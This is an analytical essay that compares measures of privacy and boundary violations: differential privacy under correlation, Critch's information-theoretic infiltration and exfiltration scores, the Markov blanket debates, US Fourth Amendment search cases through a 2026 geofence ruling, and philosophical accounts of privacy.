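In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), Kazan, Sharma and colleagues describe three ways to translate ε into a statement about an attacker's beliefs. The first assumes that the attacker knows every other record, and the second assumes that people's records are independent. The third compares the attacker's beliefs with and without a person's data. They find no general reason to prefer one, though they warn that assuming independence may be unreasonable for contagious diseases.

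The choice can matter a great deal. In an example that Kazan and colleagues adapt, employees say whether they feel supported by their manager, who sees only a noisy count. The manager initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain employee said no, and ε = 0.1. If he knows everyone else's answer, the count will leave that probability between 48 and 52 percent. If he knows only that his 20 employees always agree with each other, the count could raise it to about 88 percent.

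Designers who want to limit what people can infer from correlated records can treat a correlated group as a single record, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) points out that the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. The village clinic would have to add noise with an average size of 1,000 to a count that can't exceed 100. Another option is Pufferfish privacy, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed in 2012. The designer specifies which secrets to protect and which correlations are plausible, and adds only as much noise as those require.

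Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, apply a similar standard to deletion requests. They argue that deleting a record isn't enough if the remaining ones reveal what it contained, so they hide some of those too. Suppose an app records each day whether a woman visits a clinic, and she asks it to delete Monday's record. Suppose also, using probabilities from one of their examples, that her chance of going on Tuesday is 0.2 if she went on Monday and 0.01 if she didn't. A recorded visit on Tuesday would then multiply the odds of a Monday visit by 20.

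Hiding Tuesday's record only when it shows a visit would be useless, because a blank would reveal the visit as clearly as the record does. The app also has to hide some of the days when she stayed home. To keep the odds from changing by more than a factor of 2, it must hide about 15 percent of those days. Massny and colleagues prove how to do this with the fewest deletions for a longer series of yes-or-no records in which each day depends only on the day before.

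The calculation requires knowing how strongly the days are correlated. If Monday visits actually lead to Tuesday visits 40 percent of the time, a blank would multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 2. McSherry considers assumptions about independence impossible to validate, and so is any other assumption about how people's data are related. The limit on the effect of a single record holds whatever those relationships are.

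## How a formal measure of agent boundaries classifies the cases

A database already specifies whose record is whose, but protecting what is inside an animal, a person or a country requires first deciding where the inside ends. Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* uses probabilities to draw that line and measures in bits how much information gets out by the wrong route. The scores do not consistently follow either the causal or the epistemic reading.

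### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. He divides each state into four parts:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera
- A, the active boundary: the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as a person's speech
- P, the passive boundary: the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light on her retinas
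- E, the environment, which is everything else

The division loses nothing, so the four parts together contain every detail of the world. With a prime for the value one step later, the two measures are

Infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Exfiltration is the average amount that the interior reveals about the outside's next state to someone who already knows everything else about the present. Infiltration is the average amount that the environment reveals about the agent's next state to someone who already knows everything else about the present.

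Critch calls the boundary perfect when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, with actions as the only outward influence and perceptions as the only inward one. But zero exfiltration guarantees only that such a person would learn nothing new from the interior about what happens next outside. In two of the cases below, exfiltration is zero even though the secret directly influences the environment. Similarly, the environment can directly influence the interior when infiltration is zero.

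Exfiltration also measures how much worse a forecast of the outside gets if it ignores the interior. In Critch's terms, a situation rule predicts the outside from A, P and E, and a decision rule predicts the agent from V, A and P. If error is measured as relative entropy from a perfect forecast, the best situation rule's error equals the exfiltration, and the best decision rule's error equals the infiltration.

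These values are for a single step. Critch leaves open whether to combine them across steps by an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The choice can matter a lot, since an agent that leaks one bit in only one of 1,000 steps has an average exfiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit.

Both measures are closely related to transfer entropy. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) uses the name "complete transfer entropy" for the version that conditions on every other source that influences the target.

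### Scores for one secret bit

Suppose the interior contains a secret bit S, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The scores below are derived from Critch's formula rather than taken from his essay.

If a hole in the boundary copies S directly into the environment, the exfiltration is 1 bit. If the hole lets out only S ⊕ K, as in a one-time pad, the exfiltration depends on where the key K is.

If the environment already contains K, anyone who knows the whole environment can decrypt the message, and the score is 1 bit. The score is also 1 bit if K is in the interior, although nobody outside can then work out S. The message still reveals whether S and K match, which is a fact about the interior, and exfiltration counts any such fact. Replacing V with S in the formula would measure only information about S, and the score in this second case would fall to 0.

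If a coin toss produces K during the step, K isn't part of the present state. The ciphertext is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the interior contains, so the exfiltration is 0.

This makes the score depend on how finely the model divides time. For example, a device might toss a coin for the key and send the ciphertext a millisecond later. With two-millisecond steps, both events can fall in the same step, which gives a score of 0. With one-millisecond steps, the key is part of the state before the device sends the ciphertext, and the score is 1. Critch writes that he could add a parameter for the resolution of time steps but doesn't think it crucial, although it is crucial for encryption.

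Silence doesn't cause this problem, because the measure treats a quiet environment as a state like any other. Suppose a click escapes through the hole if S is 0 and nothing escapes if S is 1. If both values are equally likely, a null message that bypasses the active boundary scores 1 bit, the same as if each value produced a different actual message. If S is 0 only one time in a hundred, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because the usual silence carries about 0.014 bits and the rare click about 6.6.

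For a common cause, suppose a switch U in the environment has already set S and is about to set a lamp. Someone who knows E knows the switch's position, and so knows what the lamp will do. Knowing the interior adds nothing, so the exfiltration is 0. A modeler who left out the switch would wrongly get 1 bit. If the switch set S without going through the agent's perceptions, that earlier step had an infiltration of 1 bit. The exfiltration is also 0 for McLean's audit file, provided the user's entry is held somewhere outside that file before reaching the user's own.

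When the agent announces S, the secret first becomes part of A′, which exfiltration doesn't count. One step later the words reach the environment, but the formula now conditions on them. Both steps therefore score 0. A confession under threat also scores 0. So does a blush, because Critch assigns features to the active boundary by what controls them, not by what the agent intends.

The last case is the awkward one. Let S be the result of a medical test. The patient remembers it, and a sealed copy lies in a laboratory. A thief who has never seen the copy uses a scanner to read the result directly from her brain. The secret has affected what the thief sees, and the thief has learned it, so this is a leak on either reading. But the laboratory is part of E, and someone who knows all of E already knows S. The exfiltration is therefore 0. In general,

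I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E) ≤ H(V | A, P, E),

and the right-hand side is 0 whenever the rest of the present state determines the interior. If the laboratory's copy were wrong one time in ten, the scan would score 0.47 bits.

| What an outsider sees | Exfiltration (bits) | Does S affect it? | Does the outsider learn S from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, through a hole | 1 | yes | yes |
| S ⊕ K, with K in the present state | 1 | yes | not without K |
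| S ⊕ K, with K tossed during the step | 0 | yes | not without K |
| A click or silence, through a hole | 1 | yes | yes |
| A lamp with the same cause as S | 0 | no | yes |
| S, as the agent announces it | 0 | yes | yes |
| S, through a scanner, with a sealed copy outside | 0 | yes | yes |

The announcement scores zero by design, since Critch wants to measure only what bypasses the agent's actions. The scanner also scores zero, but this is a defect that arises partly because the formula treats the whole environment as one observer, and so counts the thief as knowing what is in the laboratory.

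James and colleagues explain that conditioning on one of two sources removes the information that is redundant between them and adds the information that is synergistic. The measure therefore counts the synergistic bit carried by a ciphertext whose key is outside, and excludes the scanner's bit, which the sealed copy makes redundant.

### The choice of a distribution

The lamp and the scanner both score 0, and no statistic could give them different scores because their probabilities are identical. In both cases, the secret, the relevant part of the environment and what the outsider sees next always agree. The only difference is that the lamp takes its value from the switch, while the scanner takes its value from the patient's brain. Changing only the patient's memory would change the scanner's reading, but changing only S in the lamp case would not change the lamp.

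This is a good reason to measure informational and causal separation separately. Janzing and colleagues object that conditional mutual information, like Ay and Polani's flow, can miss a strong influence when the source is a copy of another variable. Their own measure, which cuts the link, gives 1 bit for the scanner and 0 for the lamp. But it still gives 0 for the key tossed during the step, unless the model lists the coin as a variable.

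A related objection is that exfiltration depends on a distribution over histories, which someone has to choose. In Critch's model, this distribution comes from the world's transition probabilities and an initial distribution over its states. If the laws are deterministic and the initial state is certain, there is only one possible history. Anyone who knows the distribution then already knows the whole history, so infiltration and exfiltration are 0 for every way of dividing up the world. A line through the middle of an animal would be as perfect a boundary as its skin.

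Less extreme distributions raise the same problem. Suppose a diary lies in an unlocked drawer, and nobody opens the drawer in any history in the model. The diary's exfiltration is 0, as it would be if the drawer were locked. The measure can distinguish an unlocked drawer from a locked one only if the model includes histories in which someone tries to open them. The score then depends on how often people try and how good they are at picking locks.

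Even if the actual world has a single correct distribution, the unlocked drawer still scores close to 0 when visitors are rare, though its owner may care more about what would happen if one came. Janzing and colleagues similarly distinguish factual influence, which depends on how often each input occurs, from potential influence, which allows for inputs that rarely or never occur. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because there is little data on the effects of rare inputs. For a boundary, potential influence seems the better guide, since people mostly want a lock in case a burglar comes.

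A causal model of the mechanisms would help, because it implies what a visitor could do with an unlocked drawer even if none has tried. But Janzing and colleagues point out that observation alone can't show how a mechanism responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even if one knows which variables influence which. The patient's memory and the laboratory's copy always match, so to find out which one the scanner reads, somebody would have to change one of them or already understand how the scanner works.

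### Do blankets belong to models or to the world?

Critch describes his boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest group of other variables that, once their values are known, makes the set independent of everything else. In a causal graph, it consists of the set's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Pearl introduced the idea as a property of graphs, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to the physical boundaries of living things. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) warns against confusing these two uses with each other or with the algorithms that search for blankets in data.

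Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that much of the literature confuses "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be features of the system being modeled. They criticize a simulation in which Friston let particles interact, took the eight most densely connected ones as the interior and traced their Markov blanket. The blanket surrounded the interior like a cell membrane. But Friston had to choose the interior before he could find the blanket, and he built the graph only from the particles' electrochemical interactions, although they also exerted Newtonian forces on each other.

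The other example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and the patient's brain can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the interior, the neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, although it is clearly not part of the patient.

Critch's scheme puts the hammer in the environment because the interior doesn't control it, but how the scheme classifies the blow depends on the model's level of detail. The blow is infiltration in a model that goes straight from hammer to neurons, but if the model includes the stretched tendon as part of the passive boundary, the blow reaches the neurons through perception and infiltration is 0. Critch would presumably say that the state of the world has to include the tendon, since he requires a complete description. That settles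 the classification in principle, though nobody has such a description of a patient.

The journal also published 35 commentaries on the article. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted the distinction but preferred a continuum to a sharp divide. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) went further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that Friston blankets can't serve their proponents' purposes even if one accepts them as a theoretical construct.

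The dispute affects what an exfiltration score measures. If the distribution over histories describes a modeler's uncertainty, the score depends partly on the modeler. If it describes physical chances, the score is a fact about the world, specifically about the agent and its surroundings together. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which classifies objects by how their blankets behave, likewise acknowledges that its definition of an object type is specific to an environment.

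Critch hopes for something more objective, and speculates that respect for boundaries could become a norm among very different kinds of agents because they could all share the concepts of mutual information and causation. But two agents who used the same formula but assumed different distributions would still disagree about whether a boundary had held.

### Causal blankets

A Markov blanket in Friston's sense requires the interior and the environment to be independent at each moment, given the boundary. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal blankets* that this rules out ordinary memory. Suppose a woman remembers a bit that is also recorded in an old photograph, and she is neither looking at the photograph nor talking about it. Her interior and the environment share a bit that is nowhere on the boundary, so the condition fails. Critch's measures avoid this problem because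 they measure influence from one time step to the next. If the memory and the photograph both simply persist, infiltration and exfiltration are 0.

As an alternative, Rosas and colleagues define a "causal blanket" for any two processes, such as an agent and its environment. They group together the agent's histories that lead to the same predictions about the environment, and the active part of the blanket records only which group the actual history belongs to. The sensory part does the same for the environment's histories and predictions about the agent. They prove that every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabeling, so having one doesn't distinguish an agent from half a rock.

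The blanket accounts for the connection between the two sides better in some cases than in others. Rosas and colleagues measure the shortfall as the information shared by the two processes' next states, given both of their pasts. If a coin tossed during a step sets both the secret and the lamp, this shortfall is 1 bit, although infiltration and exfiltration are both 0.

Causal blankets cannot detect leaks, however, because anything in the agent's past that helps predict the environment automatically belongs to the active part. If S escapes through a hole, S itself counts as active, and nothing is left that could bypass the boundary. Critch's exfiltration can be positive only because he uses a different criterion for what counts as an action. Rosas and colleagues also guarantee conclusions about what would happen under different conditions only for fully observed systems. In other systems,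 causal blankets capture only what helps with prediction, despite their name.

### Crossings that the agent allows

Critch doesn't count every boundary crossing as a violation. In his example of the two paramecia, Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule free to operate, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane too, the exchange respects Bailey's boundary even though DNA crosses it. Critch compares this to respect for people's autonomy in the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects.

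We can't tell from the number of bits whether Bailey opened up or Alex punctured the membrane. If DNA passes directly from the environment into Bailey's interior, infiltration is positive either way, and the same DNA could give the same score.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an essay that simplifies Critch's account, drops the distinction and defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. By that definition, surgery that a patient requested would be a violation if the instruments acted directly on her interior. Reading her mind would not be a violation, because information only flows out, although the essay describes exfiltration as a loss of privacy. The definition also excludes attacks that arrive through perception, such as fraud. One commenter objected that forcing attackers to use the expected route "doesn't help very much".

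Critch's account is harder to apply to a stolen secret. The scanner that read the patient's test result needn't have disturbed anything in her brain, so her decision rule works as before, but that rule didn't lead her to let the scanner in. In Bailey's case, the rule kept working and also led to the decision to open the membrane. The theft is therefore not a boundary violation if a violation requires interference with the rule, but it is one if it's enough that the patient's rule didn't lead her to allow the crossing, whatever the exfiltration score.

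## How US search law treats intrusion without learning and learning without intrusion

American judges have decided cases much like that of the scanner, in which someone learns what is in a private place without entering it. They have also considered intrusions from which the police learned nothing. Their rulings show what they judged to be a violation when there was only intrusion or only learning.

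The cases arise under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan explained that judges must decide whether the police conducted a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime is usually reasonable only if a magistrate has issued a warrant based on probable cause. If the police did not conduct a search, they needed no warrant, however much they learned.

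US law today has two tests for a search, and meeting either is enough. Under the trespass test, the police conduct a search if they physically intrude on a person's body or property to get information. Under the other, they conduct one if they violate an expectation of privacy that the person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

Police physically intrude on a place when they or their equipment enter it, whereas causal flow runs from the secret to whoever observes it. A microphone outside a wall doesn't intrude on the room, but what it picks up depends on what people say inside.

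### Telephone taps and microphones

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that wiretapping was not a search because the agents had not trespassed on the suspect's property. Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle. Federal agents tapped telephone lines in the streets and in the basement of an office building, and listened for months without entering his home or office. They learned in detail how the business worked. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment should cover every unjustified intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed".

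Under the trespass test, tiny physical differences were decisive. In 1942 the Supreme Court found no violation when agents held a listening device against an office wall and heard private conversations on the other side. In 1961 it found a violation when police overheard private conversations by pushing a spike microphone into the wall of a row house until it touched a heating duct. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) describes the 1961 ruling as forbidding any physical invasion of a home, "by even a fraction of an inch".

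The Court abandoned this approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth, without penetrating it, and recorded Charles Katz placing bets. The Court held that this was a search because Katz had justifiably relied on the booth's privacy. Anyone could see him through the glass, but he had shut the door to keep people from hearing him. The reasonable-expectation test comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion.

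Agents learned what Olmstead and Katz had said in nearly the same way, from a signal that each man's words affected outside his property. The rulings differ because the Court had changed its mind about whether listening without entry could be a search.

### A beeper in a can of ether

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Karo* (1984) considers placing a tracking device separately from using it. James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from a government informant, who told the Drug Enforcement Administration that they planned to use it to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, agents put a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a can of their own and added the can to the shipment. Karo took the cans without knowing about the beeper.

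The Court held that handing over the can was not a search, because as long as nobody monitored the beeper, "it conveyed no information at all". Nor was it a seizure, since the beeper didn't meaningfully interfere with anyone's possession of the can. At most, the beeper was a technical trespass on the space it occupied. The Court acknowledged that the beeper made a later invasion of privacy possible, but held that a potential invasion isn't a search, because otherwise a police officer would be conducting a search by walking past houses with a powerful microphone switched off.

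This approach differs from judging privacy by whether someone could gain access. Justice John Paul Stevens objected to it in a separate opinion, comparing the beeper to a plumber in the bathroom, whose presence makes a bath less private even if he isn't looking.

Agents later used the beeper to confirm that the can was inside a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. No agent had entered the house, but the Court held that this was a search, just as if one had secretly gone inside to check. Even agents who had watched the can go in would learn from the signal that it was still there.

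A year earlier, in *United States v. Knotts*, police had used a beeper to follow a container of chloroform by car from Minnesota to the area of a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the beeper revealed nothing that people couldn't have seen from outside the cabin. The device worked the same way in both cases, so the outcome depended on whether it revealed something about the inside of a home.

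The agents in *Karo* also learned about a private space by smell. The beeper led them to a storage facility but was too imprecise to show which locker held the ether, so they found the right one by its odor. The Supreme Court held that this was not an illegal search. The contents of a closed locker had affected what the agents smelled, and the agents had learned what was inside, but they had used only their sense of smell.

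### Heat from a house

In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 a.m. they scanned the building from a car with a thermal imager, which shows differences in heat. One wall and the roof over the garage were hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighbors' homes. The agents concluded he was using high-intensity lamps. They got a warrant based on the scan, his utility bills and tips from informants, and found more than 100 plants.

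The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the scan was a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to get any information about the inside of a home that they couldn't otherwise have got without physically intruding, at least if the technology is not in general public use.

Stevens dissented because the imager had measured only heat on the outside of the house, which was exposed to the public, and the agents had inferred the rest. He thought it absurd to call that inference a search. By the majority's logic, he wrote, an officer would have searched a dark house if he used an infrared camera to watch a man carry a pizza into it and inferred that someone inside liked pizza.

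Scalia replied that the microphone in *Katz* had likewise picked up only sound that had already left the booth. Even an image from through-the-wall radar needs interpretation, and in *Karo* the agents had to infer from a radio signal that the can was in the house.

Scalia has the better argument about inference. Anyone who learns a hidden fact from an observation has to infer it, even when the observation is of a lamp that copies the fact. The agents had a new observation, which the lamps inside the house had affected, so they were not just reasoning further from what they already knew.

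Stevens was more persuasive in arguing that the scan revealed little, since the images were vague and few homeowners would care who noticed their warm walls. The majority answered that every detail of a home is intimate, so an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only a rug has still conducted a search.

The dissent also pointed out that a passerby can sometimes tell that a house is warm because snow melts on its roof. Scalia thought this irrelevant, because one way of learning a fact can be a violation even if another way is not. Police might learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, but that wouldn't entitle them to break in and count.

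Kyllo's lamps also raised his electricity use, and the Court did not object to the agents' use of his utility bills. The exception for technology in general public use makes the rule depend even less on what the police learn. If thermal imagers became common enough, the same scan might no longer be a search. Stevens called this "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy would probably grow as more people had the devices.

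### A car and a phone

*United States v. Jones* (2012) revived trespass as a basis for finding a search. Police had attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and recorded its movements for 28 days. They had obtained a warrant but installed the tracker after its deadline. All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why.

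The majority opinion in *Jones* relied on the physical intrusion on the Jeep. It held that a trespass is not a search by itself, but becomes one if the police are trying to find something or obtain information. It also held that obtaining information is a search only if the police do it through a trespass or an invasion of privacy. McLean required the observation to depend on the secret, but the majority required only an attempt to learn something. Installing a tracker that broke down before sending any data would therefore presumably still be a search.

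The government also installed the beeper in *Karo* to obtain information. The *Jones* majority distinguished the cases by when each man got the property. Karo accepted a can that already had a beeper in it, while Jones already had the Jeep when police attached the tracker.

Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. The Supreme Court later explained that following someone for weeks used to be so difficult and costly that people could assume the police would rarely do it.

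This reasoning became more important when police could track people without attaching anything. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's wireless carriers without a warrant. The records showed which cell sites his phone had connected to, an average of 101 times a day. Each connection placed him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, and together they put him near the robberies.

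The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people can't reasonably expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to someone else. The Court had applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter* it declined, 5–4, to extend the doctrine to phone location records, because phones go nearly everywhere their owners go and people can hardly avoid creating the records. It held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether getting records for a shorter period would be one too.

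### Nineteen phones near a credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police couldn't identify him, but he had appeared to be talking on a cell phone as he approached, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say which phones were in a given area at a given time. This one covered phones within 150 meters of the credit union for an hour around the robbery.

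The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had turned it on. The police used the warrant in three steps:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the area during the hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, still without names | 9 |
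| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it.

*Carpenter* had already held that getting days or months of location records is a search. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the central issue in *Chatrie* was whether getting a few hours of records is also a search. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that it is. Location History was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 meters, 720 times a day on average, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Justice Kagan added that two hours is long enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

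The government conceded that following someone into a home this way would "probably" be a search, but argued that Chatrie hadn't gone home during the two hours. Kagan replied that whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds. Besides, records showing that Chatrie wasn't at home also reveal something about him.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the reasonable-expectation test. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should violate his privacy when an officer could legally have followed him for just as long. Gorsuch relied instead on property. He reasoned that the records were among Chatrie's "effects", even though Google stored them, because Google's terms called them the user's own information and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them.

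In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts rather than Chatrie's files, and that nobody owns the facts about where he has been. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could have asked its proofreader whether he was at the credit union. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect secrets through property rights alone, because owning a diary doesn't give a person ownership of the events it records.

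The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were illegal, because the officers themselves chose whose data to examine more closely. Three of the nine users in the second step had traveled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital. Google has since moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

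### Policing, property and remedies

Even a trespass that reveals evidence may not be a search. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), officers walked past a locked gate and "No Trespassing" signs and found marijuana growing in a farm field. The Court held that people can't reasonably expect privacy in open fields. Neither intrusion nor learning is therefore enough to predict how judges will rule:

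| What the police did | Physical intrusion on the person's property? | Did they learn what they wanted? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped Olmstead's calls | no | yes | no |
| Recorded Katz from outside the booth | no | yes | yes |
| Gave Karo a can with an unmonitored beeper | at most technical | no | no |
| Monitored the beeper inside a house | no | yes | yes |
| Followed a beeper on public roads (*Knotts*) | no | yes | no |
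| Scanned Kyllo's house for heat | no | yes | yes |
| Tracked Jones's Jeep | yes | yes | yes |
| Got location records from a company (*Carpenter*, *Chatrie*) | no | yes | yes |
| Walked into Oliver's field | yes | yes | no |

Some of this inconsistency arises because the law is meant to control the police. A neighbor who scans Kyllo's house out of curiosity doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment, although Kyllo might object just as much. And because police usually need a warrant for a search, judges have a reason not to call ordinary police work a search. Scalia suggested in *Kyllo* that the Supreme Court may have been trying to preserve its rule that warrantless searches are presumptively unconstitutional when it decided that merely looking at a house is not a search. A court may therefore rule that something is not a search because it thinks police should be free to do it, even if it crosses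 someone's boundary.

Property law also decides questions that have little to do with how much an intrusion reveals. Jones's case depended partly on his having the Jeep before the government attached the tracker. Defendants can generally object only to violations of their own rights, so a suspect whom police identify through a cousin's DNA profile can't object on the cousin's behalf.

The usual remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from trial, so courts hear mostly from people against whom the police found something, and seldom from people like the other 18 phone users in *Chatrie*. Excluding evidence may also free a guilty person, which gives judges a reason to define searches narrowly or limit the remedy. In *Karo*, the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence from the house in Taos because the agents had enough other information to justify the warrant. Alito thought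 Chatrie had virtually no chance of getting the evidence against him excluded, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith.

Judges who apply the reasonable-expectation test must already have some view of which intrusions on privacy are acceptable, which further weakens the test as evidence. Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect.

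These cases also don't include learning from a common cause. Whenever the police learned a secret, they learned it from its effects, such as sound, heat, a radio signal or a company's records. An officer could learn what is on a suspect's television by tuning her own set to the same station, but a judge would be very unlikely to call that a search of his home.

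## Which test of a boundary violation fits the cases

A judge who decides whether the police conducted a search is also deciding whether they needed a warrant. Philosophers writing about privacy can set such consequences aside. Some defend a view close to the epistemic reading of a leak, while others look at what an outsider did, or could do, to get the information.

Many philosophers of privacy distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation of the right to privacy. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, imagines John telling Frieda that he has twice divorced his current wife when his friend Bill walks up unnoticed and can't help overhearing. John has lost some privacy, but Bill has not violated his right to it. A boundary violation is more like a violated right than a loss, so a good theory of how people lose privacy could still be a poor test of whether someone has crossed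 a boundary.

### Knowledge, access and control

David Matheson proposed in 2007 that a person has privacy about a fact, relative to somebody else, exactly when the other person doesn't know it. Blaauw accepts the basic idea but thinks privacy comes in degrees, because a belief that falls short of knowledge can still reduce the privacy of the person it is about. Suppose Bill tells a secret to a compulsive liar, who repeats it truthfully to John. John can't know the secret on a liar's word, but Bill no longer has full privacy. A lucky guess would not reduce Bill's privacy, since the guesser would have no good reason for the belief.

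How much Bill loses presumably depends on what John thinks of his informant. If John knows the informant is a liar, hearing the story should make him less confident that it is true.

Don Fallis, who came up with this example, also thinks causation matters: someone loses privacy about a fact when the fact is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with another person's belief in it. He took this condition from Goldman's theory of knowledge, which also allows connections through a common cause. A woman's genetic test could therefore reduce her brother's privacy, even though his genes had no effect on her result. Blaauw finds the condition too restrictive and holds that any kind of justified belief can reduce privacy.

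Other philosophers hold that privacy is lost only if someone accesses the information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If the stranger has not opened it, he says, he has lost control of the diary but no privacy. Suppose she then pretends to have read it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He would be as frightened as if she had read it, but Macnish would still say that he had lost no privacy.

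Control theorists judge a violation by whether a person can decide who gets the information. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in 1975 that if a man invents a device that sees through walls, his neighbors can no longer control whether he looks at them, but he doesn't violate their right to privacy until he aims it at their house.

One reply is to redefine control. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, drops the requirement that a person be able to stop others from finding out. A person keeps their privacy as long as any information that reaches others does so because that person chose to share it. Suppose the stranger in the café has decided to read the diary by three o'clock and is too strong to resist. At five to three the owner asks her to read the last pages, and she does so because he asked. He couldn't have kept those pages from her, but in Menges's view he has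 lost no privacy. The account also implies that someone who tells a friend a secret loses no privacy. Macnish thinks they do lose some, in exchange for intimacy.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, discuss the right to privacy rather than privacy itself. They argue that a person loses the relevant kind of control only when somebody tries to get her information and she can't prevent it. By this test, Thomson's inventor hasn't violated anyone's right, because he hasn't tried to get any information yet. A man who taps his neighbor's phone violates the neighbor's right even if the neighbor is on vacation for months and the man hears nothing. The majority in *Jones* also didn't require the police to learn anything, though it required a physical intrusion as well as an attempt to obtain information. But someone who tries to look and can't be stopped nearly always succeeds. In a later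 paper, *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz argued that with this definition of control, the control account collapses into the access account.

### Data that nobody reads

The dispute gained practical importance in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, were collecting internet and phone data in bulk. Nobody at the agencies looked at most of the data. Keith Alexander, then the director of the NSA, said its programs protected Americans' privacy, while critics considered them a massive invasion of privacy.

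Macnish and Menges both conclude that nobody loses privacy when their data is collected but not read, though neither thinks this makes the collection acceptable. Macnish points out that people who fear an agency has read their messages behave much as they would if it had, and may stay away from lawful protests. Collecting the data also makes it more likely that someone will read it later. The agency decides whether to read it, and would benefit from doing so while other people bore the harm.

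Menges gives the example of Anna, who emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. Until an NSA employee reads the record of this email, Anna could still tell the agency about it herself, so she keeps the kind of control he thinks matters. But that control doesn't help her much, because someone who cares what an agency knows about her therapy probably wants to keep it from the agency, and Anna can no longer do that. Menges accepts that she has lost some protection against the agency's power, which could grow even if only machines analyzed the data, but he doesn't call this a loss of privacy.

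Mainz and Uhrenfeldt hold that the NSA did violate people's right to privacy, whether or not an employee ever looks. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, tries to explain how that could be true if nobody's privacy was diminished. In one example, a man hides a camera in someone's house and never watches the footage. He has learned nothing but still seems to have violated the owner's right. Munch argues that the right protects people from certain kinds of inquiry, and that an inquiry starts when someone begins to gather evidence. The man with the camera has begun one, even if he never finishes it. Someone who buys an X-ray device and leaves it in the box has only acquired the means to inquire.

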